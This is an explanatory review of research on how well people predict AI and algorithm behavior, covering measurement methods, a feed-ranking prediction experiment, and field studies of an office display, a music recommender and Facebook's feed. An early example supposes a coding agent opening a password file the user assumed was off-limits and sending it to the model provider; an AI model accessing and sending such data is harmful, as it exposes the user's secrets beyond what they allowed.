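# How accurately people predict an AI's behavior after brief interaction

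## What does it mean to predict an AI, and how is it measured?

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system form expectations about what it will do next and where it will fail. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tested the accuracy of these expectations for systems ranging from music recommenders and chatbots to driver assistance and aircraft automation. This accuracy matters because lawmakers and companies often count on ordinary users to catch an AI's mistakes, and users who cannot predict what a system normally does will have trouble noticing when it does something else. The European Union's AI Act, for example, stresses effective human oversight. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when outputs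 may be inappropriate or harmful.

A user's picture of a system is usually called a mental model, a term from cognitive psychology. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), gives an example. A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI that reads and edits files on its own, to fix a bug in a project folder that also holds a file of passwords. The programmer has entered that file in .gitignore, a list of files that the version-control program Git should leave out of the shared project, and assumes that the agent will leave the file alone too. But the list applies only to Git, so an agent with access to the folder may still open the passwords and send them to the company that runs the model.

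The programmer's assumption is part of a mental model, the internal picture of a system's behavior that a person uses to anticipate what it will do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explaining AI to its users, a good mental model helps someone interpret and predict a system, mentally simulate it, and know its limits. Mental models are also simplifications. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2023 article, describes them as a way to make predictions with little mental effort, so some inaccuracy is to be expected.

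Knowing how a system works is different from knowing what it will do. The programmer may know that a large language model drives the agent and still wrongly predict whether it will open the password file. A colleague who has watched the agent open such files all week can predict this correctly without knowing how the agent works. Researchers often make a related distinction between "structural" mental models, which concern a system's inner workings, and "functional" ones, but they define "functional" differently. Rismani and colleagues use it to mean knowledge of how to use the system, while other researchers use it to mean knowledge of how the system behaves. A user can have the first kind of knowledge without the second.

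### How researchers find out what users believe

Researchers use terms loosely because their methods are loose. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a systematic review from LMU Munich, examined 88 empirical studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one particular system, while others asked what people believe about a whole class of systems. The second group revealed lay theories, also called folk theories, which are informal, partial beliefs about how a system works, held by people who cannot see inside it. One example is the belief that coding agents obey .gitignore. Such a belief is hard to grade because it may be true of one product and false of another, whereas a forecast about what a particular agent will do in a particular folder is either right or wrong.

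The review also found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, especially in work on predictive and explainable AI and on driver assistance. Comparisons across fields therefore call for caution. If drivers appear to understand their cars less well than listeners understand their music recommenders, some of the gap may come from how researchers asked the question. Some studies in the review assume neither a functional nor a structural model and instead treat people's mental models of AI as analogies or as pictures of something human-like. The review ends with nine guidelines to help researchers choose methods more deliberately.

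Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families: interviews and open questions; thinking aloud and teaching the system's workings back to the experimenter; drawings and card sorting; and structured judgments, which include both comprehension scales and prediction tests. Only prediction tests measure predictive accuracy, the share of a system's outputs, actions or successes that a person predicts correctly before seeing them. But an interview could quickly expose the programmer's mistaken belief about the password file, which a prediction test would miss unless it included a case with such a file.

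### Four things that studies measure

In the most literal kind of prediction test, the experimenter shows a person an input and asks for the exact output the system will produce, such as a label, a film or a move. Researchers use the word simulatability for how well a person can do this. Those who study explanations often use it more narrowly, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) does, to mean how much an explanation helps someone make that prediction. Their studies therefore tend to compare people's predictions with and without an explanation.

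Exact prediction gets harder as the number of possible outputs grows, and simple right-or-wrong scoring then starts to hide things. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper, faced this problem with an AI agent that played an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe. They asked 69 people with no background in AI to predict the agent's move at 17 points across three games. On an open board there are many wrong squares and usually one right one, so nearly everybody can fail a hard item, just as nearly everybody can pass an easy one. The researchers therefore used a measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed. The agent gives every square a score, its estimated percentage chance of winning minus its estimated percentage chance of losing, and the prediction error is

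|score of the square the agent chose − score of the square the person chose|

If the agent picks a square with a score of 40, a person who predicted a square worth 38 has an error of 2, and a person who predicted one worth −10 has an error of 50. Right-or-wrong scoring counts both predictions as equally wrong. When Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of the agent's explanations, they saw a difference on one of the 17 predictions with right-or-wrong scoring, and visible differences on six when they measured the size of the error. This measure requires the agent's own score for every option, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

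Hamid and colleagues also had participants write down how they thought the agent worked, and scored those explanations separately from the predictions. This is good practice because a person can easily do well on one and badly on the other.

A less demanding test is to predict only whether the system will succeed. People can often foresee that a system will fail on a certain problem without knowing which wrong answer it will give. Conversely, someone may predict exactly which messages a spam filter will block and wrongly believe that all of them are spam. For oversight, predicting success is usually more useful. The programmer with the coding agent has little need to foresee every line of the repair but does need to know whether to check it carefully. This requires learning the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

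Some researchers change the input and ask people to predict what the AI would do. For example, they might ask whether an agent would still open a password file if it were outside the project folder, or whether a loan system would still refuse an applicant if their income were higher. These counterfactual questions distinguish people who have understood the AI's rule from people who only remember cases. A user who has seen the agent open the file ten times can predict from memory that it will open it again, but can't predict from memory alone what it will do in a folder it has never entered.

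The fourth quantity is reliance, which means acting on a system's output, for instance by accepting a suggestion or letting an agent run unattended. Researchers can log it without interrupting anyone, and it directly affects safety. Reliance is a behavior rather than a prediction, but it reflects what people expect. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that an incorrect mental model may lead people to rely on an AI more or less than they should. However, it is difficult to infer what people expect from how much they rely on a system.

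In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, for example, 48 people wrote a job application cover letter with an assistant that suggested next sentences. The researchers put a grammatical or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, and they scored higher on a quiz about how it works. But their letters needed more corrections per word than the first group's, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers had expected them to let fewer mistakes through.

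The experiment cannot show that learning how a system works makes people worse at foreseeing its errors. Participants did not have to predict which suggestions would be faulty, and no explanation of language models could have helped them do so, because the software chose the two suggestions to spoil at random. Interviews also showed that all the participants had noticed the assistant made mistakes. They said they chose suggestions for style and relevance, and they had 15 to 20 minutes to finish, so they could have expected errors and still accepted a flawed sentence because it sounded right.

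The effect may also be unreliable. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted by people who saw the short video and 11% of those accepted by people who saw the long one. The main study's analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The better-informed group also had a smaller share of native English speakers (42% versus 67%), although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result.

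There are more general reasons to treat reliance as indirect evidence. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person working alone would do worse, accepting everything is sensible even if the person can't predict any of its failures. People also turn down outputs they expect to be good. Several of Rismani's participants, for example, avoided AI assistance because they wanted a letter in their own voice. Performance on a shared task is indirect evidence too. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues used performance to measure how accurate a mental model was. Good performance may well come from good prediction, but it also depends on how well the person can do the task unaided.

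### What counts as a good score

A figure for predictive accuracy means little without its baseline, the accuracy that someone could reach without understanding the system, by guessing at random or by always giving the commonest answer. Take a chatbot that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and ask people to say in advance whether each answer will be right. Someone who says "right" every time scores 90% and catches no failures. Someone else scores 92%, which sounds excellent until one corrects for the baseline:

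(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2

The second person's improvement over a constant guess is a fifth of what perfect prediction would achieve. A score of zero means the person predicted no better than the constant guess, and a negative score means they did worse.

Another remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the AI's successes that a person predicted and the share of its failures that the person predicted. The constant guesser predicts all the successes and none of the failures, and so scores (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. The two measures can give very different results, as these four imaginary forecasters of the same 100 answers show.

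| Forecaster | Failures caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Accuracy | Corrected for baseline | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 92% | 0.2 | 60% |
| Bolder | 6 | 4 | 92% | 0.2 | 78% |
| Suspicious | 8 | 18 | 80% | −1.0 | 80% |

The cautious and the bolder forecaster are equally accurate, but one catches three times as many failures. The suspicious forecaster scores very poorly on plain accuracy but best on balanced accuracy. Whether such a person makes a good overseer depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a needless check, which can't be determined from an accuracy formula. Studies are therefore more useful when they report how many failures people caught and how many false alarms they raised, rather than a single percentage.

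A separate measure, calibration, is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. A user who reports 90% confidence in every answer from the chatbot above, which is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but still cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Experimenters can also deal with the baseline in advance by choosing test items so that the system is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Poché and colleagues did this when they had language models, standing in for people, predict the outputs of text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, such as short biographies by profession. A forecaster who always names the true category should score 50% on a balanced test. But on several datasets the language models scored above 70% when they were given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples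 of the classifier's behavior. Predicting every item the classifier got right would earn only 50 points, so at least 20 more came from the 50% of items it got wrong, which means the language models predicted at least 40% of its errors.

Poché and colleagues suspect that forecasters solve the task themselves and give their own answer as the prediction. This can match even the classifier's mistakes, because both may get the same hard texts wrong. When the researchers told the language models standing in for people to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell. People may share fewer errors with a classifier than a language model does, so the 70% figure does not carry over to them. But people can also predict by giving their own answer, so the real baseline in a human study may be well above 50%. The surest way to measure it is to test a comparison group that has never seen the system at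 work.

Balanced tests can also mislead, because few systems in everyday use fail half the time. Suppose someone correctly predicts 80% of failures and 80% of successes on such a test, then monitors a system that fails in 10 of 1,000 cases. At the same rates, they would catch 8 of the failures and raise 198 false alarms, so about one warning in 26 would be correct.

### How brief is brief?

There is no agreed length for a brief interaction with an AI, and many studies give it little thought. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, complain that research has generally treated the human decision-maker as fixed, although people's mental models change as they work with a system. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise distinguishes the mental models people hold before using an AI, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from those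 they form afterward. Interactions range in length over several orders of magnitude, from a first glance to long familiarity, and a study at one scale can miss what happens at another.

| Amount of experience | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | How far people generalize from a single success or failure | Whether they can find a pattern in the failures |
| Minutes of free use | First impressions, and the expectations people brought with them | Learning from failures, unless these are common or staged |
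| Dozens of trials | Whether accuracy rises with practice, and whether people find a regular error boundary | Whether the knowledge lasts, or extends to inputs the experimenter left out |
| Weeks of ordinary use | Which habits settle in and which misconceptions survive | What caused a change, since users choose their own inputs and the developer may update the system |

How accurately a person can predict an AI depends largely on how many of its failures they encounter. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and failures are independent, the chance of encountering at least one in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails one time in ten, that is 10% after a single use and 88% after 20. For a system that fails one time in a hundred, it is 18% after 20 uses and 39% after 50. These figures are upper limits on the chance of noticing a failure, because the user must also recognize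 it as one. A user can spot a misspelled word at a glance, but may need an hour in a library to identify a wrong legal citation.

Experimenters who have less than half an hour with participants often make the AI fail on purpose. The writing assistant in the cover-letter study was designed to spoil 40% of its suggestions, so everyone who used it saw mistakes within minutes. Participants therefore learned the behavior of a system far less reliable than most they would use outside the laboratory.

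## How well do people predict a feed-ranking algorithm after a few minutes?

A feed-ranking algorithm decides the order in which posts appear on social media. Users can see dozens of its decisions in a minute, which gives them a good chance to learn quickly how it behaves. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how much people can learn this way in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 ranking algorithms, or about 50 people per algorithm.

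Each participant first studied a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute. Each post showed its text, date and counts of likes, replies, retweets and views. Six posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, with a banner between the two groups. Participants could add more posts, eight at a time. They were told that both the text and the numbers might matter, but not what the algorithm ranked posts by.

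Participants then practiced on ten pairs of posts, choosing the post in each pair that they thought the algorithm would rank higher and then learning whether they were right (ground-truth feedback). The test consisted of 30 more pairs without feedback. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer above 15, the average score from random guessing (50%). The whole session took about 20 minutes.

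### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

Popowski and colleagues dispute many researchers' assumption that people can predict simple algorithms but not complex ones. Anyone can predict the output of a neural network that accurately separates photos of cats from photos of dogs, even though nobody can keep track of the billions of numbers inside it. The researchers started from older work on mental models, which describes learning a system as a cycle in which people notice what the system responds to, form an idea of how it behaves, and apply that idea to new cases. They proposed one condition for each step, and claimed that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three.

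An algorithm is *available* if people readily think of its concept when they look at the feed. Ranking by likes is available because likes appear under every post and most users expect them to matter. One algorithm in the study ranked posts by commas as a share of all punctuation, and although anyone could count the commas, hardly anyone would think to do it.

An algorithm is *compact* if a person can grasp its rule as one idea. Ranking by writing quality is compact because people learned at school to judge writing as a whole, even though good writing depends on many things. The study also included a "split" version, which moved a post up for good writing or for bad writing, depending on whether the post had more likes than the median. Its parts are familiar, but it isn't compact because they don't combine into an idea people already have.

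Here, an algorithm is *aligned* if it applies the concept as the person would, which is separate from whether an AI shares human values. One algorithm ranked posts by how caring they were, using a language classifier that made many mistakes on political posts. A participant could work out that caring posts came first but still classify posts differently from the classifier.

The 25 algorithms covered every combination of the three conditions.

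| Conditions met | Number of algorithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | Newest posts first |
| Available and aligned | 4 | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Compact and aligned | 4 | Largest share of odd digits in the like, reply and view counts |
| Available and compact | 4 | Most likes first, with some posts randomly swapped |
| Aligned only | 2 | A sum of pronoun ratio, word length and punctuation marks |
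| Available only | 2 | A blend of error-prone scores for tradition, achievement, security and conformity |
| Compact only | 2 | Relevance to winter, vaguely specified |
| None | 2 | The caring score plus the share of commas |

### Complex algorithms can be easy to predict

Participants predicted 85% of the pairs correctly when their algorithm met all three conditions, and 54% when it failed at least one. Corrected for the baseline, these scores are 0.70 and 0.08, so the second group did barely better than chance. Participants predicted even the hardest of the five algorithms that met all three conditions more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the other 20 (61.6%).

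The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the three conditions affected the odds of a correct prediction, individually, in pairs, and all together. Only the three-way interaction, which is the extra effect of meeting all three conditions at once, differed reliably from zero. Its coefficient was 1.826 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 6.2.

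The odds of a correct prediction were about 9 times higher for algorithms that met all three conditions than for algorithms that met none, because the model's seven coefficients add up to 2.192. The paper gives this odds ratio as 6.2, but that figure includes only one of the seven effects. Meeting exactly two conditions helped very little. For a typical participant, the model's estimates imply about 48% accuracy when no condition holds, 53% to 58% when exactly two hold, and 89% when all three do.

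An algorithm's complexity mattered much less. Three of the five predictable algorithms relied on large neural networks. One used Perspective API, a classifier that some platforms use to moderate comments, to put the most toxic posts first. The other two used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to score posts, one on writing quality and the other on how far they presented facts instead of opinions. Participants predicted all three at about 80% or better without knowing anything about the networks. But their accuracy was within ten points of chance on the comma-counting algorithm, which a programmer could write in a few lines.

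These scores combine what people learned with what they already expected. The study had no comparison group that made predictions without first seeing a feed. Someone who simply assumed that popular posts come first would have scored close to 100% on the algorithm that ranked by likes, and participants did predict that algorithm significantly better than the other four that met all the conditions. The same assumption would have produced a score of about 70% on the algorithm that put the newest posts first, because the newer post in a pair usually had more likes. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the period before practice, so its results can't show how much people learned from looking at the feed and how much from the feedback.

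### What participants believed

After the test, participants described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did. Two researchers rated each description from 0 (no real match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match). Only 133 of the 1,250 participants scored 2 or 3, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. The paper reports that these 125 were 61% of the participants with such an algorithm, but there were five such algorithms with about 50 participants each, or about 250 people in total, so the share was about half. The other half could not say what the algorithm was doing, even under the best conditions.

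People who could state the algorithm's rule had little trouble using it. Average accuracy was 97.5% for people whose theory matched the rule completely, 90% for those with a strong match, and 55% for those whose theory was entirely wrong. Finding the rule was harder. Misalignment often kept people from settling on the correct idea at all, though Popowski and colleagues had expected it to cause trouble later, when people applied a correct idea and the algorithm disagreed. One participant's algorithm put factual posts first, but with random errors mixed in. The participant began with the right theory, that it ranked news above opinion, but gave it up and ended with no theory.

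Wrong theories mostly came from what people already believed about social media. Among participants whose algorithm did not use engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44% thought it did. Participants also wrongly thought that posting time mattered (19%), that the algorithm favored one political side (17%), or that it favored controversy (6%). Some participants reported checking dates and likes and ruling them out.

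Feedback often made people's theories vaguer. More than 50 participants described starting with a simple theory, getting practice pairs wrong, and adding factors to account for the errors. One began with posting time, added engagement after a few wrong answers, and then wondered whether political content also mattered. People who did this rarely said how the factors combined. This omission makes a theory nearly impossible to refute, because some weighting of date, likes and politics will fit almost any pair after the fact. It also makes the theory useless for prediction. If one post is newer and the other has more likes, a theory that both factors matter gives no reason to pick either post.

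The researchers argue that such loose collections of factors lead to overconfidence because people never test the whole theory. This is plausible, but the researchers don't report how participants' confidence compared with their accuracy, and many participants with wrong theories admitted they were unsure.

### Right answers from wrong theories

Some people predicted very well without understanding the algorithm. About 8% of participants, or roughly 100 people, got at least 80% of the pairs right with a theory that matched the true rule weakly or not at all. Random guessing would get only about one person in 1,250 to that score, so luck can't explain these results. They succeeded because features of the posts were correlated. For example, in the feed that ranked by likes, the post with more likes also had more replies, retweets and views in every pair that the researchers compared. A participant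 who wrongly believed that the algorithm counted retweets would still get every pair right.

Other correlations arose by chance in the posts the researchers had collected. One participant, whose algorithm ranked posts by (likes − 20 × retweets) / views, always put the shorter post on top and scored 87%. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns had near-perfect scores because they had noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old ranked low. Neither algorithm used post length or age.

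Someone with a wrong theory of the algorithm will still predict correctly whenever the theory happens to agree with it, and how often that happens depends on the posts. Suppose someone predicts that a writing-quality algorithm will put the less toxic post first. On the study's posts, ranking by toxicity and ranking by writing quality agreed on 85% of pairs, so this person would score 85%. In a hobby forum where everyone is polite, posts would differ little in toxicity, and the same person would score close to chance. Someone who understood that the algorithm ranks by writing quality would do about as well in the forum as on the study's posts.

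Popowski and colleagues confirmed this in an earlier experiment, described in the paper's appendix. When they picked sets of posts without the correlations that participants had been exploiting, accuracy fell. High accuracy on familiar material is thus weak evidence that a person has the right mental model, and counterfactual questions are a better check. For instance, researchers could ask participants where a short post would rank if its author doubled its length and changed nothing else. A person relying on length would expect the post to fall, while one who knew the rule would expect no change.

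### Does the experiment confirm the theory?

The researchers registered their hypothesis before they collected the data. The five algorithms labeled as meeting all three conditions were the five most predictable of the 25. If the labels had nothing to do with predictability, the chance of this result would be 1 in 53,130.

The labels are more open to doubt. The researchers decided which conditions each algorithm met by argument rather than measurement, which risks circularity. If the comma ranking is "unavailable" because people don't think of commas, and the evidence for that is that they fail to predict the ranking, then the theory doesn't explain the failure. The appendix suggests two independent measures, neither of which the study used. To measure availability, researchers could show people a feed, ask them to list rules that might have produced it, and count how many mention the right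 feature. To measure alignment, they could compare the algorithm's ratings with each person's own.

When the researchers assigned the labels, they also already knew how people had performed on some of the algorithms. They had run an earlier version of the experiment with 12 algorithms and reused nine, including all five that met every condition. In that earlier version, people predicted these five better, as a group, than the rest. The researchers expected all 16 new algorithms to be hard, so the final study was a fresh test of the claim that people fail when a condition is missing, but not of the claim that they succeed when every condition is met.

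The earlier version, also pre-registered, had mostly supported the theory, with one exception. Participants did significantly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, which the researchers had labeled as available and aligned but not compact. As a result, availability and alignment together had a significant positive effect, contrary to the theory's claim that the conditions help only when all three are met. The researchers found from participants' descriptions that many had scored well using guesses about the algorithm that were unrelated to the ratio. A simulation showed that those guesses could account for the unexpected accuracy, and the follow-up with uncorrelated posts supported this explanation. The researchers dropped the algorithm from the final study because of its correlations and because a rule with two features was a borderline case of compactness.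 They also dropped two others that were hard to classify, one random and one that behaved as if random.

The researchers' explanation is convincing because they tested it with new data. But correlations can make it look better than it is, and they did not exclude algorithms for being correlated. Writing quality, one of the five successes, agreed with low toxicity on 85% of pairs, and unusually few participants described it completely compared with the other four. Some of those who predicted it well may have been sorting posts by politeness. The factual algorithm agreed with low toxicity on 77% of pairs. Both algorithms might well have stayed predictable on posts without these correlations, but the researchers didn't test this in the final study.

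Many of the algorithms that failed a condition were also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Unsurprisingly, people miss a ranking by odd digits, or by relevance to winter when the posts rarely mention winter. Borderline cases are a better test of the theory. The two best-predicted algorithms outside the top five were the noisy version of most likes and one that ranked posts by how much they were about time, both with accuracy slightly above 60%. This suggests that the conditions are matters of degree. The researchers agree, and they can't say how many features make a rule too complicated or how much noise makes it misaligned.

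The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a complex algorithm can be easy to predict if it reliably carries out a familiar idea. It gives much weaker evidence for the "if and only if" claim, because testing that claim requires a way to measure familiarity and reliability before the predictions come in.

### From the experiment to real feeds

The 85% figure is probably close to the best that people could do with these algorithms, because every test pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. It is easy to tell a very toxic post from a harmless one, and a classifier is least likely to err on such posts. Neighboring posts in a feed would be much harder to order, and real users never see the posts at the bottom of the ranking. The task also did not require participants to find an error boundary, which the researchers note may take more knowledge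 of an algorithm's inner workings than predicting its usual behavior.

Most commercial feeds probably don't meet the conditions. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds to maximize outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits per day. Users can't see a post's effect on session length by looking at it, and a mix of such goals is not a single idea. Popowski and colleagues therefore expect people to predict real feeds less well, but they did not test a platform's current algorithm or a personalized one. Personalization could make prediction easier if "it shows me what I like" is an accurate theory. Their participants also had only minutes to study an algorithm that never changed, whereas users form theories of real feeds over weeks or months while platforms keep adjusting the algorithms.

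A field experiment on X suggests that people often miss changes to their feeds when nobody asks them to look. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 users who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For a week, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents. It moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. The first group saw 91% fewer such posts than its control group, though these posts had made up only about a tenth of the average feed. Afterward, 74.2% of all participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

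The 74.2% includes the control groups, whose feeds the extension left in their original order and who were right to notice nothing, so it is not a failure rate. The study also did not ask participants to predict how the extension would rank a post. But the conditions for learning were also far worse than in the laboratory, where participants knew that a rule existed, saw the posts it ranked highest and lowest on one page, and got ten rounds of feedback. A user whose feed has quietly lost its angriest posts has no second feed to compare it with.

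## Does understanding of a recommender or office assistant improve over days and weeks?

In Popowski and colleagues' tests on feed algorithms, participants had only minutes to learn, but they found out after each practice pair whether they had been right. People who use a system at home or at work have far more time but usually get no such feedback. A few field studies have followed these users, mostly by asking them how they think the system works.

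### Six weeks with an office display

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in a university's human resources department. The researchers mounted a screen outside each of four managers' offices. The screen showed a color between red and green, a computer's estimate of whether the manager could be interrupted at that moment. A statistical model made the estimate from signals such as typing, mouse activity, open computer windows and sound in the office. To train the models, the researchers had asked each manager once an hour, over three months, how interruptible they were. The models agreed with the managers' own reports at least 93% of the time, and the researchers then froze them so that they wouldn't change during the study.

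Eight people who reported to these managers took part for the full six weeks. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four more times about a week apart, asking what the system could sense, which inputs mattered most, and how it turned them into a color.

Participants' beliefs about the inputs improved only in that they discarded wrong ones. They named fewer inputs as the weeks passed, and a larger share of those they named were correct. The average number of correct inputs hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last.

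Their reasons for discarding an idea weren't always good. One participant correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", but this was a guess about what an employer would dare to install, not an inference from the display. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change in the display, and concluded that the system didn't use sound. Sound was important in all four models, but the estimate depended on several inputs at once, so a single conversation may not have been enough to change the color.

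Participants' ideas of how the system combined its inputs changed little between interviews. Two people thought it went through a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager was on the phone. Two thought it worked out what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was, with web browsing near the bottom and a large report near the top. Three thought it compared current activity with the manager's average, which was closest to the truth.

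The eighth participant believed throughout the study that the manager set the color by hand from inside the office. When the interviewer asked why the display might show red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". Half of the screens also listed up to three inputs that contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected". This participant saw one of those screens every day and took the list to be the manager's justification for the color she had picked.

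Correcting a detail of an explanation is much easier than replacing the whole explanation. A person can stop believing in the cameras and keep every other belief about the system, but someone who stops believing in the remote control needs a new explanation for every color they have seen. Adding an exception is less work, and other participants did this too. One person, who had seen a display jump between colors, decided that the system had a "confused" state. Another decided that a calendar appointment overrode everything else, although the software never read the managers' schedules.

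The list of inputs made no measurable difference to what people believed. Participants who learned of a new input from the screen one week had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the next, except for sound. Two of the three people with the most accurate picture had never seen the list. Tullio and colleagues suspect the list didn't help because it named inputs without showing how the system combined them. Such a list can help people correct details but offers little help to someone who misunderstands the system's structure.

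Eight people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the list, and only one person held the remote-control theory. Participants may also have had little reason to learn. People filled in 43 short surveys at the managers' doors but said in only nine that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt.

More fundamentally, the researchers never asked anyone to predict the color. Someone who thinks the manager sets it by hand will expect red during a tense phone call and green on a quiet afternoon, and may often be right. But if a busy manager leaves the room, that person would expect the color to stay red, whereas the system kept estimating from its sensors and sometimes showed an absent manager as interruptible. Interviews with eight people are therefore much weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than a test that scores each prediction.

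### Five days with a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, studied more people and used a quiz instead of interviews. They gave AuPair, an internet radio service they had built, to 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom had any background in computer science. Participants used it for five days, and the researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, and could then rate songs, complain that a song was too mellow, tell the station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music, or exclude music from a particular decade.

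Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty participants had another 15 minutes on how the system worked. They learned which features of a recording it measured, and that its descriptions of artists came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. They also learned how it judged two artists to be similar, which it did with a standard formula called tf-idf. The formula gives the most weight to words that are common in descriptions of one artist and rare in descriptions of others, so "Merseybeat" steers a station better than "oldies" does.

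The quiz had six questions, which participants answered on the first day and again on the fifth. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four actions that might achieve it. The researchers scored a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and multiplied this by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, based on how many of the options the participant had been able to rule out:

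soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

The score ranges from −24 to +24. Someone who guesses at random gets a quarter of the answers right on average, which gives an average score of 6 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −3 at the lowest confidence and −12 at full confidence. The score therefore depends on both knowledge and calibration, although the researchers found nearly the same differences between the groups when they left confidence out.

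The participants who had learned how the recommender worked scored higher on the quiz on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly over the five days of use. But the other group's confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while the taught group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. The two groups therefore ended up about equally confident, though one understood the recommender less well. The gap in confidence was significant on the first day but not on the last. The paper reports no significance test for the rise itself.

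Use alone can also improve people's impression of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whichever version they used. These ratings don't show whether participants became better at predicting its behavior.

The radio station may have been hard to learn from. A listener who asks for something more energetic and hears a slow song may not know whether they used the wrong word, the song was one unlucky choice, or the library had nothing better. AuPair had music by about 5,300 artists, and some participants complained about the selection. Kulesza and colleagues mention earlier research in which people did learn the main features of a system, such as gesture-recognition software, through repeated use. Users of such software can presumably see at once whether it has recognized a gesture.

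It is less clear whether sounder mental models gave people better control of the music. Only the listener knows what a station should have played, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Quiz scores at the end of the study predicted neither answer, and the taught group wasn't significantly more satisfied. People whose scores improved more between the two quizzes tended to rate the effort as more worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in those ratings.

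Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people who improved their mental models became better at adjusting the recommender, but the evidence is thin. They report nine such comparisons, and after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant result is that satisfied listeners also thought the effort worthwhile. People may also have learned more because their stations happened to respond well. The researchers doubt this because people who made more adjustments improved more only in the taught group (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). With groups of 30 and 32 people, however, that difference could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.13).

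### What years on Facebook left undiscovered

Five days may be too short to learn how a recommender works, but some Facebook users had missed a basic fact about their feeds for years. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook at least daily. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any stories out. These 25 thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or didn't visit often enough.

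The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had put in their feeds. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought were silent had been posting all along. One had concluded from a friend's absence in the feed that the two of them weren't close. Like the office worker who thought her colleague had forgotten to press a key, these users had changed their beliefs about a person rather than their theory of how the machine worked.

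How long people had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filter, but how they used it did. Those who knew visited about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. None of the six people who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew. But people who suspect a filter may also be more likely to look for the settings, so active use may be partly a result of awareness.

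Frequent users aren't reliably more aware of algorithms either. *When knowing more means doing less*, a 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, found that those who used social media most knew less about its algorithms.

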